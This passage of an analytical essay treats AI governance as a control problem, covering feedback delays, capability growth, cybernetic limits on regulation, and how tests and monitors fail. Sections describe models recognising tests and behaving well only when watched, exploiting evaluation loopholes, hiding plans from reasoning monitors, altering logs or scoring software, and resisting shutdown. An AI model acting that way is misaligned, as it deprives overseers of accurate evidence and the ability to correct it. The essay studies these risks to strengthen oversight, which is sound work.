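Delay still matters for suppression, because it determines how early a government has to act. Reported cases keep rising for days after a lockdown, and active cases, the number of people who are ill, peak even later. In Italy, active cases peaked at 8 times their level when the government intervened, and in France at 10 times. Suppose a country has enough intensive care beds for an epidemic of 100,000 active cases. If it expects an eightfold rise, it has to act before there are 12,500 active cases, when most of the beds are still empty.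 Casella suggests that politicians without mathematical training might not grasp this factor until it was too late.

Casella did no detailed error analysis and assumed that the population mixed fairly evenly. He notes that no theorem shows that every feedback policy would face the same restrictions as the linear controllers he analysed. He also found that growth slowed in France well before the lockdown could have had any effect. He doesn't know why, but suggests that news from Italy may have frightened people into changing their behaviour, in which case the public's own feedback response was faster than the government's.

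### Applying the limit to AI

The growth rate of AI hazards is unknown, but METR has estimated the growth rate of one measure of AI capability, the "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first estimated that it doubled about every seven months, using models released since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

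Other estimates from 2026 fall between these. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 4.2 months for the tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. The choice of starting date explains much of the disagreement. An estimate with a recent starting date reflects any acceleration, but it relies on fewer models and is more sensitive to errors in measuring them. In March 2026, METR corrected its values for recent models downward by up to a fifth, so 89 days may be slightly too short.

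The table below illustrates, but does not forecast, the delays that these doubling times would allow if a hazard grew exactly as fast as the time horizon.

| Doubling time | Theoretical limit | Åström's rule for robust control | Casella's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10 months | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |
| 4 months | 5.8 months | 1.9 months | 0.9 months |
| 89 days | 4.2 months | 1.4 months | 0.7 months |

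The delay covers the whole control loop. A company's safety team can sometimes complete the loop within weeks, whereas a new law usually takes years. On these numbers, no legislature could control such a hazard by passing a new law each time it changed.

However, task length is only a proxy for hazard. Some dangers may barely change until a model can complete a particular task, such as helping with a difficult step in making a weapon, and then rise suddenly. A controller would then have no steady doubling to follow. A longer time horizon may also add little danger if only a few trusted people can use the model.

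Growing exposure can also make a hazard grow faster than capability, because the two growth rates add. Suppose better capabilities double the harm from a given amount of use every four months, and use doubles every eight. Total expected harm would then double about every 2.7 months. Improving safeguards would slow this growth, because the rate at which they reduce harm is subtracted from the other two rates.

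The measure is also becoming less useful. In May 2026, METR said that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it had already estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks at least that long. Anyone using this measure to guide decisions would need longer tasks to tell whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

### Can limits build up faster than capability?

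A 2026 system dynamics model simulates AI regulation over time as a set of stocks that fill and drain through connecting flows. In the model, advances in AI make further advances easier, but they also cause harm and raise the risk of losing control. Public anger then leads to regulation, which limits AI capability. Activists speed up regulation, while companies that profit from AI obstruct it.

The most useful result comes from a smaller model that the team built to study how anything can stop a self-reinforcing process. It has a growing capacity, a limiter that builds up in response, and a gap between them. Its reported behaviour corresponds to two simple equations:

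*growth of capacity = r × gap*

*growth of limiter = c × gap*

The gap therefore changes at a rate of (*r* − *c*) × *gap*. If *c* is less than *r*, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity grows linearly. Capacity levels off only if *c* is greater than *r*, meaning that limits build up faster than capability accelerates. Starting levels affect when capacity levels off and how high, but not whether it does.

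Capacity can still grow a lot when control is only slightly above the threshold. In these equations, it grows by a further *gap* / (*c*/*r* − 1) before it levels off. That equals the present gap if limits respond twice as fast as capability accelerates, and ten times the gap if they respond only 10 per cent faster.

These equations assume that the limiter responds immediately. If it responds to the gap as it was a time *τ* ago, the gap follows the same equation as the hazard above, with *r* as the growth rate and *c* as the strength of correction. The correction must then be stronger than the team's threshold but weaker than a maximum set by the delay. This upper limit qualifies one of the team's recommendations, to strengthen the response at each stage, for instance through public reactions that exceed the harm an incident has caused. A stronger response helps if governments react quickly,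 but with a long delay it could lead to harsh restrictions that arrive after the danger has changed, followed by a backlash and renewed neglect.

The model can't show which side of the threshold the world is on, because its creators set its numbers largely by their beliefs about cause and effect and revised it when the results seemed implausible to them. They did no sensitivity analysis to test whether the results hold under reasonable changes in the assumptions, and they describe the output as somewhat arbitrary. The threshold in the smaller model is sounder because it follows from simple mathematics, but nobody has measured either of the two rates for AI.

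### Does governance need to steer this precisely?

The delay limit of 1.44 doubling times applies to a controller that keeps returning a hazard to a chosen level. AI governance may not need to do this. A government could let capabilities grow and order developers to stop before capabilities reach a dangerous level, much as governments suppressed COVID-19 instead of holding infections at a chosen level. If the order stops growth, its exact strength doesn't matter and the delay limit no longer applies.

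As in the epidemic, the delay would then determine how early to act. If the hazard doubles every four months, a government with a two-month delay must act when the hazard is at about 70 per cent of the dangerous level, while one with a 24-month delay must act when it is at less than 2 per cent. At that stage the hazard could look trivial, and it would be hard to persuade anyone to halt a profitable industry.

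Stopping AI development is also less effective than stopping transmission in an epidemic. An epidemic shrinks once transmission falls because infected people recover. When developers stop training new models, the existing models, published methods and downloaded weights remain. Use of these models can keep growing, and the hazard may grow with it.

Any controller's response also has a maximum strength. Stein explains that this limit makes an unstable process controllable only within a certain distance of its target. Suppose a hazard grows by 17 per cent a month, and regulators can remove at most 10 units of it a month. Once the hazard passes about 59 units, it grows by more than 10 units a month, so even their strongest response can't reverse it. A long delay makes it more likely that the hazard will pass this point before the first correction arrives.

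Another reply is that governments can act on early signs. If a correction takes six months but a reliable warning appears two months before the hazard changes, the effective delay is four months. That is below the theoretical limit of 5.8 months in the example with a four-month doubling time. If-then commitments rely on such warnings.

Early signs tend to be less reliable, though. In *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of controlling COVID-19. A government can respond to new infections, which it learns about early but measures badly, or to the number of patients in hospital, which it measures well but later. They found that control could become unstable either way, because infection data are inaccurate and hospital data are delayed. AI regulators face a similar choice between test results, which arrive before release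 but may not reflect real use, and confirmed incidents, which are better evidence but arrive after the harm.

### Will the growth continue?

The limit also depends on the hazard continuing to grow exponentially. If growth slows, the permissible delay gets longer. Middleton and Miller show that if a process only accumulates what goes into it, and doesn't compound, a suitable controller can tolerate any delay. A hazard that rose by the same amount each year would therefore be far easier to govern than one that doubled each year.

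AI research could instead speed up growth, because better AI systems help researchers build their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this feedback is strong enough to produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even without more researchers or computing power. METR, where Cunningham works, funded the work.

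They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research organisation Epoch AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

*return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1*

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast the inputs to research grow. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points to a model's capability. A model one point better than its predecessor would therefore have to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive.

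The current figure appears to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. They conclude that AI research is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

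The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one estimate they list, and research inputs still only tripled, the same formula would give a threshold of about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had increased 100-fold in six months. If inputs have grown faster while algorithms have improved at the same rate, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

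Even below the threshold, growth can remain exponential without any help from AI, because companies keep adding staff and computing power. In this model, growth would gradually slow if those inputs stopped growing, so a government that could restrict them would have some influence over the growth rate as well as the delay.

Growth could slow without government action for several reasons. Researchers might run short of good data or of computing power for experiments. AI might also speed up only some parts of research, so that progress would surge and then stall on the remaining parts. For example, if software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, improvements can at most double its speed. Public opposition may slow growth too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three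 months of 2026.

They also think that acceleration is more likely in a narrow set of abilities, such as software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. This might have little effect on the wider economy at first, but regulators would have less reason to be reassured, because AI systems also need software skills for cyberattacks. Cyberattack capabilities could accelerate while economic statistics showed almost nothing unusual.

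If the feedback did cross the threshold, the doubling time would get shorter, and so would the permissible delay. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the theoretical limit would fall from 5.8 months to 2.9. An agency that had always responded within four months would then lose control, even though it was no slower than before. To anticipate this, regulators would have to track how much each new model adds to research productivity. Outsiders can currently only guess, because companies publish almost nothing about how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems.

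## Can overseers observe enough to steer?

Even a fast control loop fails if the people in it can't tell what is happening or have no suitable response. Two classic results from cybernetics seem to imply that people can't govern anything smarter than themselves. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces, and an AI system might be able to act in more ways than its overseers can respond to. The second result is a theorem whose title claims that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, and an AI system might be too complicated for its overseers to model.

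### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby derived the law from a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player, the source of disturbances, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The entry where the row and column cross is the outcome, and the regulator tries to get one particular outcome every time.

The law applies to tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. This means that if the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the results always differ. Under that condition:

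*number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses*

Suppose a regulator has 8 responses to 64 kinds of disturbance, and each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance. Eight responses can then bring at most eight disturbances to the same outcome, so the 64 disturbances lead to at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes, however skilful the regulator is. Forcing a single outcome would take at least 64 responses.

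The game also assumes that the regulator sees every move exactly. If its instruments could only sort the 64 disturbances into four categories, at least one category would contain 16 or more. Those disturbances would all get the same response and so lead to at least 16 different outcomes. Adding responses wouldn't help, because the regulator couldn't tell which one to use.

But many real situations don't meet this condition. In another of Ashby's tables, the same response can succeed against several disturbances:

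| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ | Response δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | fails | **succeeds** | succeeds |
| 2 | succeeds | fails | **succeeds** | fails |
| 3 | fails | succeeds | **succeeds** | succeeds |
| 4 | fails | fails | **succeeds** | fails |
| 5 | fails | **succeeds** | fails | fails |

Response γ works against the first four disturbances and β works against the fifth, so two responses are enough. The regulator only needs to know whether it is facing disturbance 5.

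Shutting down the servers that run an AI model is a response like γ, because it stops the model whether the model is helping hackers, corrupting a company's records or malfunctioning in a way nobody understands. Overseers don't need a separate remedy for each problem, but they need to notice when a shutdown won't work, for instance because copies of the model are running elsewhere.

Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, also reject the popular version of the law, which requires the controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances. It ignores buffering, which absorbs some disturbances before anyone responds. If variety is measured in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, the full rule is:

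*variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − buffering*

In the example, 64 disturbances are 6 bits and 8 responses are 3 bits. A buffer that removed the other 3 bits would make a single outcome possible. Heylighen and Joslyn also give the example of a bacterium, which can only increase or decrease its random movements but usually finds food and escapes poisons.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

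Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved much less than their title claims. They counted regulation as successful when it makes outcomes as predictable as possible. They measured unpredictability by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

The proof starts with a regulator that has already made entropy as low as possible. Suppose that in some state of the system it sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome, and sometimes a response that leads to another. It could then lower the entropy further by favouring the response that leads to the more common outcome, which contradicts the starting assumption. So all the responses the regulator uses in any one state must lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one of them and drop the rest. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system, which Conant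 and Ashby call a model.

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C follows such a rule but contains no description of the house or the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, but call these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that theirs may be the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a mathematics paper, because people usually take "making a model" to mean reconstructing the system. Predictable outcomes also aren't necessarily good, since the entropy would be zero if every AI release ended in the same disaster.

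Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call an agent a good regulator if, once it and its environment are in some set of acceptable situations, they stay there. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that the agent updates with new information from its sensors. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the agent. The result covers only systems that change in separate steps and without randomness.

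This definition also makes success depend on the starting point. A regulator may be able to keep a system within acceptable limits but have no way to bring it back once it is outside them.

Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem for their claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it is trying to influence, including the later effects of its own actions. The advice is sensible, but the proof doesn't establish it. Conant and Ashby also remark that when a system's behaviour changes over time, the best rule for regulating it changes too. This point is more useful for AI governance, because a rule that was ideal for last year's AI models may be wrong for this year's.

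### How much can overseers ignore?

Ashby thought that anyone studying a very large system had to give up trying to know all of it, and should look for partial knowledge that is enough for a practical purpose. He gave a way to tell whether a simplification is good enough, using a machine with five states:

*a → e, b → b, c → a, d → b, e → e*

An observer who can't distinguish *a* from *d*, or *b* from *e*, sees only three states but can still predict every change. For example, *a* and *d* always lead to *b* or *e*, which look the same to that observer. Someone who instead lumps together *a*, *b* and *c* can't predict whether the system will leave that group or stay in it, which is a sign that the categories are too coarse.

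Regulators could apply the same check to AI by grouping models by training computing power or test scores, then seeing whether models in the same group cause similar problems. If the problems are very different, the regulators need finer or different categories. Otherwise, they can safely ignore many of the differences between models.

Neither cybernetic result shows that people can't govern systems smarter than themselves. Overseers can add responses, restrict what they have to control, or enforce a few limits and leave the rest alone, though each option has drawbacks.

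With 64 disturbances, doubling the number of responses from 8 to 16 halves the minimum number of outcomes from 8 to 4. A regulator that can only approve or ban a model could gain powers to inspect it, restrict its users or order changes. But Chin and colleagues argue that Ashby's law concerns what a system will actually do, not what it can do. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard doesn't help if its settings never let it run at full power. Similarly, the legal power to stop a training run adds nothing if the regulator would never dare to use it. Responses also have to come often enough, since, as Chin and colleagues point out, a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would be useless.

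Adding responses often means giving others more discretion, which they may use for their own purposes. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment. A delivery company that gives its drivers more freedom helps them deal with unexpected problems but also makes it easier for them to act against its interests. A government that relies on AI companies or automated monitors to handle incidents would face the same trade-off and would have to check on them too.

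Restricting AI systems can reduce the number of disturbances. If allowing models to connect only to approved tools cut the 64 kinds of disturbance to 16, eight responses could limit the outcomes to two. The main drawback is the loss of useful applications. Chin and colleagues add that enforced rules usually make the restricted party less able to deal with its own problems. For example, a ban on risky experiments could stop a company from finding flaws in its own models. Overseers would also still need good information to check that companies were obeying the restrictions.

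Protecting a few limits is closest to Ashby's view of survival. A mouse escaping from a cat can change its posture or even lose an ear and still survive if certain "essential variables" stay within limits. Governments could similarly tolerate most effects of AI and concentrate on preventing a few, such as mass-casualty weapons or systems that nobody can shut down. Eight responses to 64 disturbances might then be enough, if all eight remaining outcomes were tolerable.

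Some limits can be protected passively, as a tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of blow. Others need what Ashby called skilled counter-action, and his example is a fencer without armour who has to watch the opponent closely. Either way, overseers have to choose the right limits in advance and give up steering everything else. A harm that grew slowly without crossing any limit would go uncorrected.

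These options weaken the sceptical argument but don't refute it. In Ashby's table, a regulator who always plays γ wins four times out of five if the disturbances come at random, but never wins against an opponent who has noticed that γ loses to 5 and always plays 5. A more capable AI system, or a person using one, may be better at finding such gaps. Overseers can ignore most of what an AI system does only if they can reliably detect the few situations their usual responses don't cover.

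### When tests run out of hard tasks

Conant and Ashby's argument favors early warning over feedback alone, because regulation that waits for errors always leaves some variation in the outcomes, which responding to causes can in principle remove. For example, a cow senses cold air through its skin and starts warming itself before its blood temperature drops.

Tests before release try to detect dangers from AI before they cause harm. If these tests stop working, overseers have to rely on incidents, and the data on these are poor. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

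Models outgrow capability tests. METR can estimate a model's time horizon only with tasks that the model often fails. As models improve, such tasks run out, which is why METR's estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

Suppose a test has only ten tasks of the greatest length. One model has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of them, and another has a 95 per cent chance. The weaker model fails four times as often, but it has about a one-in-four chance of doing at least as well on these ten tasks, so overseers could easily miss a large improvement.

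Writing harder tasks takes a lot of work, because someone has to measure how long a skilled person needs to complete them. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the human working time needed to calibrate each new task grows eightfold in a year. Testers could estimate these times instead, but that would make the scale less reliable for the most capable models.

No single test can stand in for the others. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged". When they wrote in early 2026, leading systems had achieved gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count objects in an image. A regulator who knows that a model is excellent at mathematics can't infer much about its skill in a biology laboratory.

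Testers also have to decide how to score cheating. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, for example by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks as intended, exploits a loophole in 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70 per cent if those 20 count as successes, 50 per cent if they count as failures, and 62.5 per cent if the testers leave them out.

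Whether to count loopholes as failures or successes depends on what the overseer wants to know. A company considering the model for programming work should count them as failures, but someone who wants to know whether the model can get around security controls should count them as worrying successes. Readers can't see this difference in a single published score.

### Models that recognise tests

Models also distinguish between tests and real use more often than they used to, which, according to Bengio and colleagues, could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected before release. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, since a model might simply have learned to answer cautiously when questions look like a test.

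Suppose that 10 out of 100 models would behave dangerously in real use, and that a test catches nine of them and passes every safe model. Of the 91 models that pass, one is dangerous, or about 1 per cent. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, the dangerous share of passing models rises to nearly 6 per cent. If all of them do, it is 10 per cent, the same as before the test.

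Overseers can't correct for this unless they know how often models recognise tests. In terms of Ashby's five-state machine, "passed the test" has become too coarse a category because it includes both models that behave well and models that behave well only when tested. The difference may not show until after release.

Some companies have begun to treat a model's ability to recognise tests and monitoring as a risk in itself. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's 2026 safety policy lists awareness of evaluations and monitors, and selective changes of behaviour under monitoring, among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. Developers can also make tests look more like ordinary use, or study what models do after release, when there is no test to recognise but any harm is real.

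Overseers can also act without knowing exactly how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The drawback is that some harmless models get expensive safeguards. As tests become less reliable, overseers will be unable to rule out danger in more models, and test results will be less help in deciding which ones need the most attention.

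### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models now produce intermediate reasoning steps before giving a final answer, which makes them better at difficult problems. When these steps are in ordinary language, overseers can read them. The "monitorability" of a model's reasoning is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading these steps. They might describe the task as a possible test or include a search for a loophole, which the answer alone might not reveal.

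Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the steps reflect what actually produces the answer, people or monitoring software can understand them, and the model needs to write them. If the model can plan something harmful without writing the plan down, overseers will have no plan to read. A more capable model might do more of its work without written steps, so this source of information could get worse just as other tests are running out of hard tasks.

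Developers could also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Suppose they penalise the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by cheating without mentioning it, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. Reasoning that doesn't mention cheating would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour than before. Developers who want to keep using written reasoning as a warning sign therefore have a reason not to train against it, even when it contains things they dislike.

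### Goodhart's law

The reasoning penalty is an example of Goodhart's law. When people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop tracking what it originally measured. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about British monetary policy in 1975.

The same can happen to a safety test. A company might be able to raise its score by ten points through either three months of safety research or two weeks of training on questions like those on the test. If nothing depends on the score, the company has little reason to do the training, and a high score is a fairly good sign of a safe model. Once a regulator requires a certain score for release, companies that are racing each other have a strong reason to choose the two weeks of training, which raises scores but may not make models safer.

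A measure becomes less reliable when more is at stake and when it is easier to raise the score without improving what it measures. Secret test questions that change often are harder to train for than a published list. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is fair, and frequent changes make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

The most serious damage is to second-level correction, in which overseers change the rules themselves. To do this well, they need to know how well the existing rules work. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new models each year are dangerous, and that a required test catches 18 of them. Companies learn to train for the test, and two years later it catches only 6. The true number of dangerous models hasn't changed, but the official figures look like this:

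| | At first | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models developed | 20 | 20 |
| Dangerous models the test catches | 18 | 6 |
| Dangerous models released | 2 | 14 |

The regulator sees only the middle row, so it might reasonably conclude that developers have become much more careful. It might then relax the rules when it should replace the test. This feedback has the wrong sign, so it moves the regulator in the wrong direction. Reviewing the rules more often would make things worse, because each review would use the same misleading figures.

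A record free of incidents is ambiguous even without gaming. Ashby observed that a good regulator blocks information about disturbances. If an air conditioner works perfectly, someone indoors with the blinds drawn can't tell whether it is hot outside. Likewise, a year with no reported serious AI incidents could mean that the controls were excellent, that the models weren't dangerous, or that nobody noticed the incidents. To find out which, overseers have to look at the disturbances directly, for example by examining misuse attempts that the safeguards blocked.

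A regulator can also estimate what its test misses by comparing the results with those of an independent method. Ecologists use this technique to count fish. In the example, the weakened test catches 6 dangerous models. Suppose that investigators who study real use find 10, and that 3 of these are among the 6. The test has therefore caught about 30 per cent of the dangerous models that the investigators found. If it caught the same share of all dangerous models, the total would be:

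*6 × 10 / 3 = 20*

This would show that most dangerous models were passing the test. But the estimate is accurate only if the two methods have different blind spots. If investigators also tend to miss the dangerous models that pass the test, the two lists will overlap more. With an overlap of 5 instead of 3, the estimated total would be 12, and the regulator would still underestimate the number of dangerous models. A second measure is therefore most useful when companies have no reason to optimise for it and models can't recognise it, as with unannounced checks of how people are using a system. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company holds the records, so an outside regulator would need a legal right to see them.

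## What happens when AI systems can influence their overseers?

An AI system could drift off course like a rocket, or change faster than officials can track, as a virus can. Unlike either, it could also alter the measurements used to monitor it in its own favour, because it can act on the people, records and institutions that govern it. AI systems write software, summarise documents and give advice, so they may help produce the information that overseers use to judge them.

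An AI system can influence its overseers without intending to. An AI assistant that summarises a company's incident reports might leave out odd cases because it learned from summaries that did the same. A system that misled its overseers on purpose would be harder to catch, because it could adapt to their checks.

Recall the error that grows by half at every step while a controller subtracts the whole of it. Now suppose the controller sees only part of the error:

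*next error = 1.5 × true error − visible share × true error*

A controller who sees only half of the error keeps it constant, and one who sees less than half lets it grow. Suppose the visible share starts at 40 per cent and falls by ten percentage points at each step, because each new system has more influence over the reports:

| Step | True error | Visible share | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
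| 0 | 1.00 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 30% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 20% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 10% | 0.17 |

The overseers would record steady improvement while the problem got 72 per cent worse. A stronger response would solve this, but they would have no reason to attempt one.

Companies that train their models for a required test can produce equally misleading figures. An influential AI system could also interfere with the rest of the control loop. Chin and colleagues list ways a loop can fail, including distorted information, decision paralysis and badly timed action. They add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For instance, a flood of false AI-written incident reports could overwhelm a regulator.

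### How influence could reach each layer

A model that recognises when it is being tested can already distort the results its developer's safety team relies on. One with broad access to the company's computers might also change the logs or the software that scores the tests. If the team uses other AI systems to check the model, those systems' mistakes can also make the evidence less accurate.

Company leaders may ask an AI model for forecasts and advice, and they can become dependent on it. If the model writes much of the company's software, switching it off stops the company's work, so leaders have a reason to prefer the most reassuring reading of an ambiguous warning about the model.

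A small regulatory agency might need AI to review everything companies disclose. Courts need authentic records and witnesses who understand them. The public may learn about AI from AI systems themselves, and those fond of a chatbot may oppose restrictions on it. A state that relies on AI for its defence or economic growth may fear a shutdown more than an accident.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* discusses how human influence could shrink without any AI system seeking power. Machines would become more competitive than people in work, decision-making, art and even companionship, and people would use them instead. A government that needed fewer workers and soldiers might also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

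Losing one layer of oversight weakens the next, because each layer gets most of its information from the one below. Suppose a safety team, a company board and a regulator each miss 20 per cent of serious problems. If they investigate independently, all three miss the same problem only 0.8 per cent of the time. If the board and the regulator only read the safety team's report, they miss everything the team misses, so all three miss the same 20 per cent. Using the same AI model at all three layers could have a similar effect, even if each layer did its own investigation.

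Corrections sent down to lower layers can also fail. A regulator's order to stop a model achieves little if the company's staff no longer know where all the copies are. Higher layers can protect themselves with their own inspectors, direct access to records and channels for whistleblowers. Requiring a human in the loop is weaker protection. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that requirements for "human oversight" may write vague ideas of oversight and control into the rules. An official who approves AI recommendations all day without any means of checking them might satisfy such a requirement.

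### The slow chief executive

Some writers think these difficulties reflect limits that better institutions can't remove. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he suggests that such systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups much more effective than human ones.

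In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, he argues that a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it to its makers. He sets out five requirements for meaningful human control. People must be able to:

- understand the system
- change its goals
- set boundaries on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

Aguirre expects control to be a contest that people would lose to a faster and more strategic opponent. He thinks control would fail even if the system shared its overseers' aims, because it would think too quickly and in too much depth for them to supervise it meaningfully. Competition and the savings from delegating work to AI would also discourage companies from building strong controls.

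To illustrate the problem of speed, he imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the employees at a rapidly growing company. While the executive spends an eight-hour day reading reports, each employee does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary weeks. If the executive takes a week off, almost a year passes at the company. Even loyal staff have to choose which few matters to raise, and their choice largely determines what the executive can decide.

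People have some control over organisations that act faster than they do. Shareholders, for example, may vote only once a year and know little about daily business, but they rely on directors, auditors and courts that work at the same speed as the managers. Overseers of a superintelligence would likewise need helpers that work as fast as it does, and these would probably be AI systems that need oversight themselves.

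Overseers might be able to keep up with a faster model by pausing it. If a model worked 50 times faster than a person, its developer could run it for one hour in every 50, which would bring its average speed down to a person's. The developer would then lose much of the benefit of building it, and rivals that didn't pause would get ahead. Speed is therefore most dangerous when competition keeps developers from pausing, and an agreement between companies or states could change that.

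In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre allows that developers might achieve control with formally verified systems, whose important properties they have proved mathematically, if they worked with extreme care and expanded capabilities gradually. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities. His evidence from existing systems, including strategic deception and resistance to shutdown, is a reason to worry about the current path, but it can't establish how a superintelligence would behave.

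His five requirements also go beyond what is needed for governability. A regulator might shut down a dangerous system without understanding it or being able to change its goals. The regulator would still need evidence of the danger and a way to shut the system down even if it resisted.

### What the impossibility results prove

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and concludes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He accepts that people can control simpler systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program, because they can check its source code.

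One argument uses the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under "implicit" control, it waits for a safe place. Under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it needs no command and takes the passenger to the gym because it believes exercise would be good for them.

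Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people can give harmful orders, and a machine that overrules those orders is the one in control. The trade-off is real, but it doesn't rule out a tolerable compromise between the extremes. For example, a self-driving car told to stop can pull onto the shoulder instead of stopping in traffic. The passenger still decides whether the car stops, and the car avoids the worst way of obeying.

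*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) makes a mathematical argument based on computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. It follows that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something harmful. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs a harmless calculation and, once it finishes, does something harmful. Checking that program for harm would reveal whether the calculation finishes, so the checker could solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

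This proof covers ordinary software as well as superintelligence, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A cautious checker can reject every program it can't prove safe, including some harmless ones, and programmers can write software in a form that is easier to check. The proof doesn't settle whether any very capable AI would pass such a check.

Yampolskiy also quotes an argument about what could happen after a company builds an AI system and proves it safe. Someone could remove the safety features and distribute the altered copy too widely to recall, or another developer could release an equally capable system without them. A version of this problem already exists for models whose weights anyone can download. The argument shows that making one system safe isn't enough to protect people, but it assumes that the unsafe system gets out, which governments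 could try to prevent.

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Yampolskiy says people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100 per cent safe. No aviation or banking regulator meets either standard, but Yampolskiy replies that with existential stakes, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

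A small annual risk can add up. If the chance of an irreversible disaster were 0.1 per cent a year, it would be 1 per cent over ten years and 39 per cent over 500. But if overseers learned to cut the annual risk by a tenth each year, the total risk over all future years would be only about 1 per cent. So even without a guarantee of safety, eventual failure is not certain.

These invented figures also help assess another reply, that imperfect control may be enough for a limited period while researchers develop something better. This works if the people relying on it can keep the annual risk near 0.1 per cent throughout that period. If the risk instead doubled every year as systems became more capable, the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 72 per cent.

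Yampolskiy is less certain in parts of his paper than his conclusion suggests. He writes that nobody knows with any confidence whether the control problem is solvable, and that neither side has offered rigorous arguments. He also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. Christiano adds that an impossibility proof could be useful because it might help people agree not to build dangerous systems.

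### Errors in self-sufficient machinery

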